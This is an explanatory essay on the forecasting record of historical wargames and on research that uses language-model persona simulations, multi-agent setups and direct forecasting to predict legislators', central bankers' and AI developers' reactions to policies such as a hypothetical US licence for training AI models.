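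In 1942, the staff of Japan's Combined Fleet wargamed its plan to seize Midway, an American-held island in the Pacific. During the game, American bombers based on the island sank a Japanese carrier, and the adjudicators reversed the loss. Historians often cite the reversal as proof of arrogance, but Rubel defends it because the dice had given a hit to bombers flying level, which rarely hit ships.

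The real battle supports Rubel. Level bombers from Midway hit none of the Japanese carriers, and dive-bombers from American carriers sank all four. The carrier sunk in the game was the result of a lucky roll and shouldn't count as a correct forecast.

More importantly, someone asked what would happen if an American carrier force ambushed the Japanese carriers while they were attacking the island, which is roughly what the Americans did. The planners seem to have ignored the question, and did not even add search flights in that direction. Their plan depended on surprise, and they had no time to write another. CIMSEC's *Interwar-Period Gaming Today for Conflicts Tomorrow* says that Japanese officers had also come to treat game results as evidence, so a favourable ending may have reassured them more than it should have. Rubel's account of the game relies on a book by Mitsuo Fuchida, a Japanese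 naval aviator, which came out in English in 1955, after the battle had shown that the question was important.

The US Joint Chiefs of Staff ran the Sigma games in 1964 to test strategies for Vietnam, including bombing the North. Armstrong, relying on the journalist David Halberstam, reports that the officers who played found that limited bombing would fail, that unlimited bombing had some military advantages, and that not bombing was better than either. The players for North Vietnam answered escalation by sending more men south. President Johnson chose limited bombing in 1965, North Vietnam sent more men south, and the campaign failed.

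This is the best case for reading a wargame as a forecast, since it was right about both the result and the opponent. Some officials may have believed its warning and still decided to go ahead. McGeorge Bundy, Johnson's national security adviser, took part in the September game. The following February he recommended sustained bombing, but told the president that the chance of success might be anywhere from 25% to 75%, and that the policy would be worth trying even if it failed.

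In 2002, US Joint Forces Command spent about $250 million on Millennium Challenge, an exercise that combined computer simulation with thousands of live troops. It pitted American forces (Blue) against an invented state in the Persian Gulf (Red). Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine general, commanded Red. He sent orders by motorcycle courier so that Blue could not intercept them, then attacked with a mass of missiles and small boats and sank 16 American ships, including a carrier.

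The controllers refloated the fleet, which was defensible because the live troops still had weeks of training ahead. But they also restricted what Red could do afterwards. For example, they made it switch on air-defence radars that Blue could then destroy. Van Riper stopped commanding Red in protest, and Joint Forces Command announced that the exercise had validated its new concepts. The scenario was set in 2007 against a fictional country, so no real battle can show whether the attack would have worked. By Rubel's standard, the exercise found a weakness but stopped being informative once the controllers began steering it. Armstrong's advice on budgets also applies here. Elaborate role-plays have shown little gain in accuracy, so the money would probably be better spent on many cheap ones.

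From January to August 2019, the US Department of Health and Human Services ran Crimson Contagion, an exercise in which federal agencies, a dozen states and many hospitals responded to an imagined influenza pandemic. In the scenario, travellers brought the virus from China, and it infected 110 million Americans and killed 586,000. COVID-19 reached the United States in January 2020, and by 2021 it had killed more people than the imagined virus.

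The exercise did not predict the pandemic it so closely resembled, because its designers chose the virus, its origin and the number of deaths before anyone played. Participants discovered that agencies disagreed about who was in charge, states did not know how to get supplies, and American factories could not make enough masks and ventilators. The same problems recurred in 2020. The department's draft report is dated October 2019, about three months before the first American case. That was too little time to rebuild the national stockpile, so the shortages are weak evidence that officials ignored the exercise.

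| Game | Did it foresee events? | Did it foresee others' decisions? | Was it believed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naval War College, 1919–41 | The need for island bases, but not the faulty torpedoes | Most of them, by Nimitz's account, but not kamikaze attacks | Yes, after years of resistance |
| Midway, 1942 | A lost carrier, by a fluke | A participant raised the ambush | No |
| Sigma, 1964 | The failure of limited bombing | North Vietnam's escalation | Not enough to change the policy |
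| Millennium Challenge, 2002 | Nothing to compare it with | Nothing to compare it with | The sponsor overrode the result |
| Crimson Contagion, 2019 | Shortages and confusion, but the pandemic was an assumption | It had no opponent | Too little time to tell |

The last column seems to depend as much on the sponsor as on the game. Rubel calls results that threaten a sponsor "whispers" and thinks they are often the most valuable. Downes-Martin and colleagues recommend that sponsors and other interested parties play Red and never play Blue or adjudicate. Under this recommendation, a campaign group that commissioned a game about its own licence would play the developers trying to get round it.

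### Why the record yields no hit rate

The success rate of the five games in that table is not evidence of how well wargames forecast, because the games were included for being famous. Suppose, with invented numbers, that armed forces have played 2,000 games since 1900 and that each had a 2% chance of resembling some later event by luck. Luck alone would then produce about forty games that looked like correct forecasts, far more than the table lists.

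Nobody knows how many wargames have been run. The UK Ministry of Defence notes that armed forces seldom released the findings of Cold War games, for political reasons or because they were secret. According to *Plans, Pedagogy and Paper Wars*, from the Australian Army's research centre, the published historical case studies of wargames are often "illustrative, superficial and inaccurate".

Even with a complete list, scoring would be difficult because players and sponsors rarely write down beforehand what they expect or what the game implies. A game produces hundreds of moves and remarks, so after the event someone can search them for one that came true, as may have happened with the question about an ambush at Midway.

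When people act on a wargame's warning and avoid the defeat it predicted, no one can check whether the prediction was right. In 1905, the British general James Grierson ran a five-month game of a German attack on France. The Admiralty had expected to ship the British army across the Channel in seven days, but in the game it took 34, and Germany won before the British and Belgians could respond. The army then rewrote its plans. In 1914 its troops reached France in time, and Germany lost the first campaign. The game was wrong about who would win, but the Ministry counts it among the great successes of wargaming, with good reason, because it changed the plans that had led to defeat. The Ministry also credits the game with helping to bring about the Entente Cordiale, but Britain and France signed that agreement in 1904, the year before the game.

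A drafter would face the same difficulty. If a game shows a developer exploiting a gap in the licence and the drafter closes the gap, nobody will learn whether the real developer would have exploited it.

The closest thing to a systematic test is *Professional wargaming* (Curry, 2020), which examined a sample of declassified professional games, from the British War Office's rules of 1896 to recent games about Ukraine. Many contained major errors. John Curry, who runs a project that collects and publishes old professional games, infers that current games probably do too and that people trust their predictions too much, though he still considers games invaluable. The study is useful evidence that the models inside wargames are often wrong, but it doesn't measure how often the games' outcomes came true, or whether planners who played them forecast better than planners who did not. A sponsor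 could begin to find out with almost no extra work by writing down probabilities before and after each game and scoring both sets later.

### Choosing a policy on the strength of a game

Even if a wargame is meant to explore rather than forecast, anyone who changes a plan because of it must believe that the new plan will work better than the old one, and this belief is a forecast. Washingtonian recounts how a 1998 White House game about a biological attack so impressed President Clinton that he asked Congress for another $294 million for counterterrorism. Clinton had also been reading a novel about such an attack. The request only made sense if an attack was likely enough to be worth the money.

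Leading wargamers partly accept that games can help predict. Rubel calls the predictive value of what a game teaches "critical", since most games concern the future, but insists that a game can never truly predict, because war depends on thousands of accidents that no commander controls. Both claims can be true if games reveal what tends to cause what but not how everything will turn out. Perla goes further and accepts that some insights from games may well be predictions, citing Green's experiments. Perla also worries about players who leave a wargame saying they proved something in it. The less experience people have of a situation, the more a game shapes their beliefs about it, and no American official has experience of licensing the training of AI models.

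The disagreement becomes smaller once the forecast includes a probability. Acting on a danger is worthwhile if its probability is greater than the loss from acting divided by the loss that acting would prevent. Suppose that adding a clause to count all of a company's subsidiaries together would require a concession worth 1 unit, and that a developer using the loophole would do 20 units of damage. The clause is worth having if the chance that a developer would use the loophole is above 1/20, or 5%. If relocation would also do 20 units of damage, but preventing it would mean abandoning a licence worth 10, then abandoning the licence is worthwhile only if the chance of relocation is above 50%.

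A single play gives quite good support for the clause, because a loophole that players used in fewer than 5% of plays would probably not have appeared in that one. The same play gives poor support for abandoning the licence, because a developer that relocated in just 30% of plays would still have a 30% chance of relocating in any single play. Both calculations assume that the player decides as the real developer would.

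## The case that language models can play the actors

Some researchers now use language models instead of people to play the roles. They argue that the models have been trained on enough text about companies, parties and governments to play them, and that simulations are easy to repeat, which avoids the weakness of a wargame played once. Simulations of politicians and central bankers usually predict their real decisions better than a crude guess such as "everyone votes yes". In two studies of the US central bank, though, most of that advantage disappeared on decisions made after the model's training had ended.

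### Building the simulation

Simulating the bargaining over the training licence starts with writing a persona for each actor. A persona can be as short as a name, a party and a country, or it can come with an archive of the actor's own words. For *A Persona-based Rate Action Index* (2026), Helm and Dassori collected 24,333 extracts from speeches, testimony and meeting transcripts by 17 of the 19 members of the committee that sets American interest rates. Before a persona answers a question, the software looks up the few extracts by that member that are closest to the question.

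The briefing describes the situation the actors face. In a test on a past event, it must leave out anything the real actors' observers could not have known beforehand. This is easy to get wrong. The committee's transcripts are released five years after each meeting. When Helm and Dassori dated them by the meeting instead of the release, accuracy rose from 69% to 75% because the personas had access to documents that were still secret at the time.

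A language model keeps nothing from one request to the next, so the software has to supply the earlier turns each time. *Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results* (Zhu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) does this with a shared chat. In each round, every actor agent reads the same history and either writes a message or passes, and the others see new messages in the next round. At the end, each agent records its decision privately. The agents in *Modeling Hawkish-Dovish Latent Beliefs in Multi-Agent Debate-Based LLMs* (2025) share less. They see one another's decisions and revise their own over several rounds.

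The designer then chooses whether agents pick from a menu of actions or write free text. A menu is easy to score but, like Green's lists of options, may leave out what the real developer does. With free text, an agent could propose splitting a training run between two subsidiaries, but somebody would have to interpret the proposal. Agents may also talk without deciding anything, so *Point of Order* (2025) checks whether a simulated civic meeting attempts a vote when its agenda calls for one.

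In simulations of committees, the adjudicator can be a simple voting rule. *FOMC In Silico* (Kazinnik and Sinclair, 2026) simulates an interest-rate committee in which the chair proposes a rate, and the proposal passes if fewer than half the members dissent. Otherwise, the members' median preference becomes the rate. A licence game would need a more elaborate adjudicator to decide whether a developer that moves abroad can still buy chips.

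Finally, the designer runs the simulation many times, because the model's answers vary, and combines the results. If a developer relocated in 30 of 100 runs, the forecast would be a 30% chance of relocation, with a 95% interval of roughly 21% to 39%. That interval reflects only the variation between the model's runs. If the model predicts relocation more often than it would really happen, a thousand runs will narrow the interval but leave the forecast too high.

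### Cost, wording and knowledge

The saving on a single game is limited, because most of the expert time in Green's role-plays went on writing the description, and a language model needs one too. The saving is much larger for repeats and variants. *FedSight AI* (Hou, Rao and colleagues, 2025) simulated each of 16 interest-rate meetings five times, and the version of its system that used the fewest tokens (word fragments) used about 60,000 per meeting.

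Because extra simulations are inexpensive, a drafter can change one part of a rule and compare the simulated reactions. For example, the drafter could simulate reactions to the licence a few hundred times with a threshold of 10^25 operations and a few hundred times with 10^26, keeping everything else the same. The comparison would be less controlled with human players, because people who had played the first version would remember it when they played the second, and new players would differ from the old ones. *Interpreting the Interpreter* (2025) proposes a similar use for central banks, with 30 simulated traders reading a policy statement before its release to show how much they would disagree about it.

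Kazinnik and Sinclair ran such an experiment on political pressure. In their simulated meeting of July 2026, the president demanded an interest rate one percentage point below the current one. When only the chair knew of the demand and gave in to it, the other members outvoted the chair and the rate hardly moved. When every member knew, the rate fell by about 0.1 percentage points. Two other wordings of the public message had similar effects, and a public demand for a higher rate raised it by about as much. Nobody can check this result, because no real committee has faced the same meeting with and without the message. The language model may move simulated members a tenth of the way towards any forceful demand, whether or not real central bankers would react that way.

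The models' knowledge of public actors is uneven. In the study of the European Parliament described below, a small model given only a politician's name mentioned the right political group at least once for 150 of 653 members. Frontier developers and senior senators are much better documented than most members of that parliament, so a model probably needs less help to play them.

### The European Parliament

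The best evidence that models can play named politicians comes from Kreutner, Lutz and Strohmaier's *Persona-driven Simulation of Voting Behavior in the European Parliament* (2025). They took 47 votes from 2024 and asked language models to vote as each of 710 members, which gave them 27,770 individual votes to predict. All the votes took place after the stated training cutoff of their main model, Llama 3.1, so it is unlikely to have seen the results in training.

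The most successful persona listed the member's name, gender, age, birthplace, country, national party and European group. For the briefing, the researchers used the speeches the groups' representatives had given before the vote, with names removed and the order shuffled. The model wrote out its reasoning, then chose "for", "against" or "abstention". Each persona voted three times, and across all the models the three votes were the same in 87% of cases.

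About 77% of the real votes were in favour, 17% were against and 6% were abstentions. Kreutner and colleagues scored the predictions by weighted F1, which averages the F1 score of each class, weighted by how common that class is. Always predicting "for" scores 0.666. The largest Llama model scored 0.793, 38% of the way from that baseline to a perfect score. It also correctly predicted each political group's majority position in 86% of cases.

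The model almost never predicted an abstention. This barely lowered its score, because weighted F1 gives little weight to rare classes, but it would matter more when forecasting reactions to a licence, where a developer or a senator may prefer not to take a side. Kreutner and colleagues suggest that real abstentions are often strategic. A politician whose national party and European group disagree can abstain to avoid offending either, whereas a persona faces no consequences for defying its group.

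Accuracy was highest for the centre-left, liberal and green groups and lowest for those on the far left and the right. A test without personas helps to explain why. The largest Llama model voted for 43 of the 47 proposals, a record most like those of the centre-left and liberal groups. Adding personas only partly corrected this strong tendency to vote in favour, and the model still predicted too many votes in favour.

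In the other experiment, the researchers had the model rewrite every speech to argue the opposite case. The proposals did not change, so a good stand-in should have voted as before. With the same model and conditions, the score fell from 0.772 with the real speeches to 0.753 with the rewritten ones. Both scores are below 0.793 because the model answered without reasoning first. Personas from the centrist groups mostly kept their positions, but those from the far left and the right voted against proposals much more often. Without personas, the model supported 32 proposals instead of 43.

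For the licence, this suggests that a persona whose views are far from the model's defaults may follow whatever arguments are in its briefing. If a campaign group wrote the briefing, the group's simulated opponents could be surprisingly easy to persuade.

Party labels account for much of the success. The smaller Llama model scored 0.681 when given only a name, 0.722 with a name and national party, and 0.728 with every attribute. Predicting that each party votes as it usually does would have been a harder baseline to beat than predicting the overall majority. The model was also given speeches containing each group's position just before the vote, though not which group each position belonged to. Someone forecasting reactions to an unpublished licence would not have such speeches.

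### Predicting the direction of an effect

Predicting how a vote will go is different from predicting what a change in a proposal will do to it. Zhu and colleagues studied the second problem by repeating three foreign-policy experiments that other researchers had already run with people:

- a choice between responses to an epidemic, described in terms of either lives saved or lives lost
- a judgement of whether another state meant harm in a military incident, with the number of deaths varied
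- an evaluation of a peace proposal, with the same text attributed to different sides

The original participants had decided alone, in groups of equals, or in groups where advisers spoke and a leader decided. Zhu and colleagues recreated 406 groups of equals and 365 groups with leaders, with one agent per participant. In a group of equals, the median answer counted as the decision.

Three experiments, each run with two kinds of group, gave six comparisons. The simulated and human effects had the same direction in five of them. Four of the six agreed on a stricter test, which covers both direction and whether the two effects were statistically distinguishable from zero. The one reversal was in the peace-proposal experiment with leaders, where the human effect was too weak to distinguish from zero.

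This evidence is encouraging but weak. Random guessing would get at least five of the six directions right 11% of the time. The human results may also have been in GPT-4o's training data, since they appeared in 2022, before its training ended, and the effect of describing losses instead of gains is a textbook finding in psychology.

The direction of a rule's effect is easier to predict than its size because many errors leave the direction unchanged. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer has a 30% chance of relocating under a threshold of 10^25 operations and a 10% chance under 10^26. A model that overestimates relocation might give 60% and 50%. Both figures are far too high, and the difference between them is half the true difference, but the model still correctly predicts that the lower threshold makes relocation more likely. Its bias raises both figures, so subtracting one from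 the other removes most of it. The predicted direction is wrong only if the remaining error is larger than the true effect and has the opposite sign.

Zhu and colleagues' results on effect size fit this explanation. For people deciding alone, the simulation's estimates differed from the human effects by an average of 0.224 on the experiments' own scales. Correcting the estimates with a quarter of the human results halved the error. But in a separate comparison, estimates from that quarter of the human results alone had an average error of 0.086, and adding the simulated answers reduced it only to 0.085.

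The simulation was no better at finding which people a change affects most. The human data contained six cases in which a personal characteristic altered an effect. The simulation found none of them and reported eleven that did not appear in the human data.

Zhu and colleagues recommend using simulations to choose which changes to test on people. A drafter could likewise use them to choose which versions of a clause to discuss with real companies. Knowing only the direction of an effect is not enough for the decision at the end of the previous section, where abandoning the licence made sense only if the chance of relocation was above 50%. With the invented numbers above, the model's estimate of 60% would lead the drafter to abandon the licence, when the true chance of 30% means it should be kept.

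### Congress and the Federal Reserve

Other researchers have compared simulated institutions with real decisions. In *Toward a digital twin of U.S. Congress*, Helm, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave a model each member's past tweets, had it write new ones about a bill, and predicted votes from how similar the members' simulated tweets were to one another. Researchers more often simulate the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, because its committee meets eight times a year and raises, holds or cuts its interest rate each time.

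| Simulation | Model | Tested on | Accuracy | Simple rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Congress, Helm and colleagues | Llama 3 8B | 13 bills | 87% (median) | Party line, sometimes better |
| Fed, Kazinnik and Sinclair | GPT-4o | 218 meetings, 2000–2026 | 91% | No change: 66% |
| The same, since September 2023 | GPT-4o | 23 meetings | 78% | No change: 74% |
| Fed, Helm and Dassori | GPT-4o mini | 32 meetings, 2022–2025 | 69% | Repeat the last decision: 78% |
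| Fed, Hou and colleagues | GPT-4o | 16 meetings, 2023–2024 | 94% | No change: 56% |

The figure for Congress is not really a forecast. The method predicted each member's vote on a bill by learning from most of the other members' votes on the same bill, which nobody knows in advance.

Kazinnik and Sinclair's result looks the strongest. Their simulation of the Fed had a balanced accuracy of 91% across rises, cuts and holds, compared with 33% for always predicting no change. This simulation, too, predicted the direction of changes better than their size. At the 74 meetings where the Fed moved its rate, it got the direction right 92% of the time but understated the largest moves. In 2022, for example, it tended to raise the rate by half a point when the Fed raised it by three-quarters.

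GPT-4o could recall the outcome of 97% of the meetings when asked directly, so the simulation might have relied on memory instead of predicting the outcomes. Kazinnik and Sinclair argue that it did not. Nine of its ten largest errors came at meetings whose outcome GPT-4o could recall, and its average error was similar for meetings before and after the model's training ended in October 2023 (0.082 and 0.091 percentage points).

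The later period was easier to predict, so the similar errors are less reassuring. The Fed changed its rate at only six of the 23 meetings from September 2023 to June 2026. The simulation got the direction right at 18 of them, and always predicting no change would have got 17. The simulation's average error was 0.087 points, compared with 0.076 for always predicting no change. These results provide almost no evidence that the simulation has any skill, though 23 meetings are too few to show that it has none.

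Forecasts made in advance would settle the question, but so far there are few. In April 2026, Kazinnik and Sinclair recorded in advance a forecast that the Fed would cut its rate that month and raise it in June. The Fed held its rate both times. A corrected version of the simulation gets both decisions right, but they built it afterwards. They also simulated the rest of the year under four scenarios, with two possible chairs and with or without a new oil shock. None of these put the rate above about 3.62% in September. The Fed raised its rate that month (Rogers 2026, *Fed issues hawkish pre-midterm October rate hold*) and held it at 3.75% to 4% in October (Gioino 2026, *Fed holds rates steady days before the midterms*). The scenarios started from March data, so part of the error may come from their assumptions about the economy rather than from the simulated members.

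The other two Fed studies have similar problems. Helm and Dassori's personas did no better than the base rate on meetings after their model's training ended. Over the whole period, they were right only 53% of the time when asked to vote directly. The 69% came from measuring how strongly their answers to general questions favoured higher or lower rates. Asking a simulated developer about its priorities may likewise predict its reaction to a licence better than asking whether it would relocate. Hou and colleagues' agents were right at 15 of 16 meetings, but one agent gave the others the probabilities implied by financial markets. Those probabilities are already a forecast of the decision, and there is no market equivalent for a developer's reaction to a draft licence.

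Models have also played states, voting as members of the UN Security Council on draft resolutions from 1994 to 2024 (Liang, Yang and colleagues, 2025, *Benchmarking LLMs for Political Science*). A model released in 2024 may have been trained on the results of most of those votes, so even a high score would be weak evidence that it can forecast such votes.

### Whether the conversation helps

Armstrong's case for role-play depends on players responding to each other's moves. Kazinnik and Sinclair tested something close to this by removing the discussion and using a mathematical voting rule to combine the opinions their simulated members had formed before the meeting. The average error was 0.075 percentage points, slightly lower than the 0.083 with discussion. Discussion mainly increased agreement. Removing either the chair's opening or the round in which members assessed the economy increased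 dissent by about 40%.

This doesn't refute Armstrong, because members of a rate-setting committee share a goal and look at the same data, while a developer and a Senate negotiator want different things and can make each other offers. But it does mean a designer should compare agents' conversations with their separate answers before paying for the conversations.

### Old models and new tests

All these results come from models released in 2024, which are several generations behind the best models of late 2026. In the European Parliament study, the larger Llama model scored 0.793 and the smaller one 0.728 with the same persona, so current models may well play politicians more accurately. Rerunning the old tests would not show whether they do, because a model trained in 2026 has probably read the results of the 2024 votes. Kazinnik and Sinclair's current procedure avoids this problem by publishing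 each forecast five to seven days before the Fed meets. Someone drafting an AI bill could likewise record the simulated positions of developers and senators before they announce their real ones.

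## The case for predicting directly, and a test on AI policies

A drafter doesn't need a simulation to record a forecast before the real actors announce their positions. The drafter could ask a good forecaster, or a language model, for the chance that a developer would move its training abroad under the licence. People who favour this approach think role-play mostly adds sources of error. Each stand-in can misjudge its actor and the adjudicator can misjudge each move, whereas a direct forecast starts from how similar cases ended. The most relevant test, which Le and colleagues published in September 2026, partly supports them. A single prompt predicted who gains and who loses from an AI policy better than separate role-playing agents did, but the test did not cover how those actors would react.

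Direct forecasting usually follows a routine. Metaculus, a forecasting platform that runs tournaments for people and AI systems, gives its own AI forecasters a question, some background and recent news. Before giving a probability, the forecasters write down how much time is left, what happens if nothing changes, one scenario that ends in "no" and one that ends in "yes". Their prompt includes the reminder that "good forecasters put extra weight on the status quo". In the licence example, the status quo is that the developer stays where it is.

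The hard part is deciding which past cases are similar enough to count. The 2.5% base rate applies to a single AI bill in Congress. But Congress has passed 14 of these bills since 2015, slightly more than one a year, so a forecaster asked whether it will pass any AI bill next year should probably say yes. A training licence belongs to the narrower class of laws that restrict what a company may build, and we can't tell from a count by title how many of the 14 are in that class.

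### People and models as forecasters

The best AI systems now forecast about as well as the best people. In Wilson (2026), *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, a team of ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points a question, a gap too small to distinguish from luck (p = 0.935). In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals had led by 20 points. Four of the ten professionals individually beat every bot. A team of all 274 bots finished 12 points behind the professionals, so adding many weaker forecasters made the average worse.

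A second benchmark supports the same conclusion. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people who have excelled in forecasting tournaments. However, the institute last collected the superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and extrapolates from them. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that some questions meant to test judgement, such as whether Messi would outscore Ronaldo at the World Cup, can be answered from a database. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, so it has a financial interest in the answer.

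Language models also seem to forecast political questions well. In 2025, the forecaster Robert de Neufville wrote that they could not compete with the best people on social and political questions, but a year later he decided that they were close (de Neufville (2026), *Tetlock Among the Machines*). He works with an AI forecasting company, but the tournament results support his change of mind.

A drafter may not need specialists either. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* compared superforecasters with experts in fields such as AI and nuclear risk, and found the two groups about equally accurate on 38 questions that resolved by mid-2025. Green had earlier found that expertise in conflicts hardly helped people forecast them.

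### Forecasts that depend on the rule

Models' skill at forecasting ordinary questions may not carry over to conditional questions about a proposed rule. According to Alexander (2026), *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, the Forecasting Research Institute tested this about a year earlier and found models significantly worse at conditional questions. The experts Alexander consulted thought models were still behind top superforecasters on these questions in November 2026.

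Real events happen only once, so *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and colleagues, 2026) tested conditional forecasts in simulated worlds that the researchers could replay a thousand times. In one world, five computer-controlled civilisations competed in a strategy game. The researchers described the state of play to 24 language models and asked for the probability of a later event. They then revealed a fact about the intervening turns and asked again.

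When the new fact changed the true probability by more than five percentage points, the models moved their forecasts in the right direction 86% to 94% of the time. But they moved them by the wrong amount, and across all questions the revised forecasts were on average no more accurate than the originals. No model beat a base rate taken from other games, even though the base rate ignored the new fact. Zhu and colleagues' simulated experiments also mostly got the direction right but were unreliable on size. The models did better on a simulated epidemic. All 23 that Lee and colleagues scored on it beat a forecast that ignored a vaccination campaign. Lee and colleagues ran most models at the lowest reasoning setting available, so these results may understate what the models can do.

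Models also overestimated the chance of rare events. In a simulated city, the average forecast for events with an average true chance of 1.5% ranged from 5% to 30%, depending on the model. Someone who asks a model whether a licensing bill will pass or a developer will leave should expect it to overestimate the chance too.

Alexander describes a way to separate the effect of a rule from the circumstances in which it passes, which is to add those circumstances to the forecast's condition. A drafter could ask for the chance of relocation with and without the licence, and with and without a recent AI accident, then compare only the cases that match on accidents. Ten such yes-or-no circumstances would produce 1,024 combinations, which no team of people would work through but a model could. At least one company tries something similar, but nobody has yet studied how well it works.

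Few people have made checkable forecasts about AI legislation. Orrery, a site that tracks prediction markets, showed traders in April 2026 giving a 26% to 28% chance that the United States would enact a law restricting AI systems, for example by limiting training, by 31 December. The question stays open until that date. On Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site, the crowd's final forecast gave a 3% chance that the Senate would pass a moratorium on state AI laws, and the Senate did drop the provision. That forecast is poor evidence of foresight, because by then the forecasters could follow the negotiations in the news.

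At an earlier workshop, in 2023, Metaculus and the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, asked about 20 forecasters and specialists to estimate the effects of various American AI policies. Their median probability that more than ten actors would be at the AI frontier in 2030 was 51% or 68%, depending on policy towards computer hardware. On average, only five or six people answered each question, and the outcome in 2030 can test only the forecast for the policy that was adopted.

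### PolicyCast

Le and colleagues built PolicyCast to score predictions about AI policies against records. It contains 1,260 policies, including bills, regulations, executive orders and national strategies, along with 711 published expert analyses. A model receives a policy's title and a summary of up to 900 characters, with phrases such as "signed into law" removed. Some tests add earlier events or descriptions of the actors. The evidence is supposed to predate the decision, and the model makes up to three kinds of prediction:

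- passage, or whether a bill becomes law, scored by balanced accuracy
- relevance, or which actors the policy materially affects, scored by F1 for the "affected" class
- impact, or whether the policy benefits or harms each affected actor, scored by macro-F1

The main comparison covers 153 policies from 2024 or later and 34 types of actor, such as chipmakers and frontier AI labs. In the joint prompt, the model acts as a neutral analyst and judges every actor in one answer. In the alternative, a separate actor agent plays each type, reasons only from that actor's interests and doesn't see the other agents' answers. In a third version, the agents can read one another's answers and revise their own once.

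| Prediction | Method | GPT-3.5 | DeepSeek-V3 | Qwen2.5-72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance (F1) | Joint prompt | 0.39 | 0.37 | 0.31 |
| | Separate agents | 0.25 | 0.28 | 0.26 |
| | Agents after one revision | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.26 |
| Impact (macro-F1) | Joint prompt | 0.77 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| | Separate agents | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.64 |
| | Agents after one revision | 0.64 | 0.61 | 0.62 |

On impact, the joint prompt scored 0.07 to 0.12 higher than separate agents, and always giving the more common answer scores 0.39. On relevance, the separate agents showed almost no skill, with an F1 of 0.25 to 0.28. Only about 14% of actor-policy pairs count as affected, so answering "affected" every time gives a precision of 0.14, a recall of 1 and an F1 of about 0.25.

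A likely reason is that almost any organisation, when asked separately, can think of a way an AI bill matters to it. A model given the whole list can compare a chipmaker with a hospital and keep only the actors with most at stake. Le and colleagues offer a similar explanation. However, showing the agents one another's answers afterwards did not restore the advantage.

The experiment doesn't isolate that explanation, because the joint prompt also removed the role-play. Asking a neutral analyst to judge one actor at a time would have separated the two changes. *Digital Pantheon* (2026), which simulates coalitions with language models, cites research finding that role-play prompts make models reason worse. The agents also had only 40 tokens for each reply, so they could hardly reason before answering.

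The reference answers may also have favoured the joint prompt. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, extracted them from published expert analyses. Those analysts looked at each policy from outside, as a model given the joint prompt does. An agent told to think only of its own interests might judge a benefit differently than an outside analyst would, without being wrong about the actor.

### Precedents, profiles and fine-tuning

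In another test, the researchers added 16 labelled precedents to the prompt. Each gave an earlier policy, an actor and the answer (benefit or harm). The precedents improved the impact score in eight of nine combinations of model and method, by up to 0.07, and the joint prompt still came first for every model.

Richer personas were much less dependable. Descriptions of what each actor does, wants and fears helped GPT-3.5, but they cut the score of DeepSeek-V3's separate agents from 0.61 to 0.45. Adding the precedents to the same descriptions raised the score to 0.72. These results suggest that someone preparing a simulation of the licence should spend time on past cases rather than personas. Past cases also improved experts' forecasts when the experts used structured analogies.

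Le and colleagues went further by fine-tuning a model, which means continuing its training on examples of one task. They trained Qwen2.5-7B, which is about a tenth the size of Qwen2.5-72B, on roughly a thousand impact examples and 631 relevance examples from before 2024. A single gaming graphics card was enough for the training. They grouped the actors into 12 broad categories for this test.

| Model, on 12 broad categories | Relevance (F1) | Impact (macro-F1) |
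|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, before fine-tuning | 0.10 | 0.51 |
| DeepSeek-V3, prompted | 0.39 | 0.56 |
| Qwen2.5-72B, prompted | 0.40 | 0.67 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, fine-tuned | 0.62 | 0.85 |

Part of this large gain may come from the small model learning patterns in the automatic process that produced some of the labels in both the training and test data. On a separate test with named organisations, where a person had researched every answer, the best fine-tuning raised the impact score only from 0.61 to 0.69. That smaller gain is probably closer to what a drafter could expect for OpenAI or Google.

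The fine-tuned model's results also complicate the argument against role-play, because they suggest that answering in a role doesn't have to ruin a prediction. Its impact prompt told it to answer as one type of actor at a time, as the separate agents did, and this small model scored 0.85 after training on past cases. That score isn't comparable with the agents' 0.60 to 0.65 because the test sets differ.

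### Predicting passage

For passage, the researchers used 99 bills that had already succeeded or failed, 38 of them adopted.

| Method | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|
| Jurisdiction only | 0.86 |
| Prompt with bill text | 0.80 |
| Prompt with bill text and earlier events | 0.89 |
| Eight agents, three rounds and a synthesis | 0.96 |

The jurisdiction rule predicts whether a bill will pass using only whether it is a US federal bill, since almost all of those fail. It beat a language model that was given the bill's text and the federal enactment rate. But the rule is useless to someone drafting an American licence, because it makes the same prediction for every bill in Congress. Its score of 0.86 comes entirely from separating bills in Congress from those in other legislatures.

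Adding earlier events put the model slightly ahead of the rule. The sample is so small that the difference between 0.86 and 0.89 is only about two to four bills. Nearly two-thirds of the bills had no recorded earlier events, so the whole improvement came from the rest. Many of the events came from expert analyses published after the bill's date. The events may have happened earlier, but the experts knew more about the bill's progress when they chose which ones to mention.

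The multi-agent score of 0.96 would be the best evidence for simulation in PolicyCast, except that 64% of the bills date from before the models finished training, so their outcomes may have been in the training data. Le and colleagues also lack complete records of which models and bills were used in some of the passage tests, and they don't treat these tests as a controlled forecasting experiment.

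Background events can help with one prediction and hurt another. On a subset of 17 policies, the same sort of events lowered the joint prompt's impact score by 0.05 to 0.07 for all three models.

### Twenty rounds of conversation

PolicyCast also tested whether agents predict better after talking. On 20 policies, Qwen2.5-72B's agents started with an impact score of 0.73 and then communicated for 20 rounds in one of three ways. Sending messages to chosen partners lowered the score by 0.09, and showing everyone's answers to everyone lowered it by 0.04. Debate between opposing agents left the score unchanged, mainly because the agents revised only 4% of their answers.

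When agents messaged chosen partners in a test on a larger set of 151 policies, DeepSeek-V3's accuracy rose from 59% to 65%, but its macro-F1 barely moved, from 0.59 to 0.61. Qwen2.5-72B's accuracy also rose, while its macro-F1 fell slightly. The conversations were moving agents towards the more common answer, which raises accuracy but not macro-F1. *Digital Pantheon* cites a related finding that agents in debates often give in to the majority.

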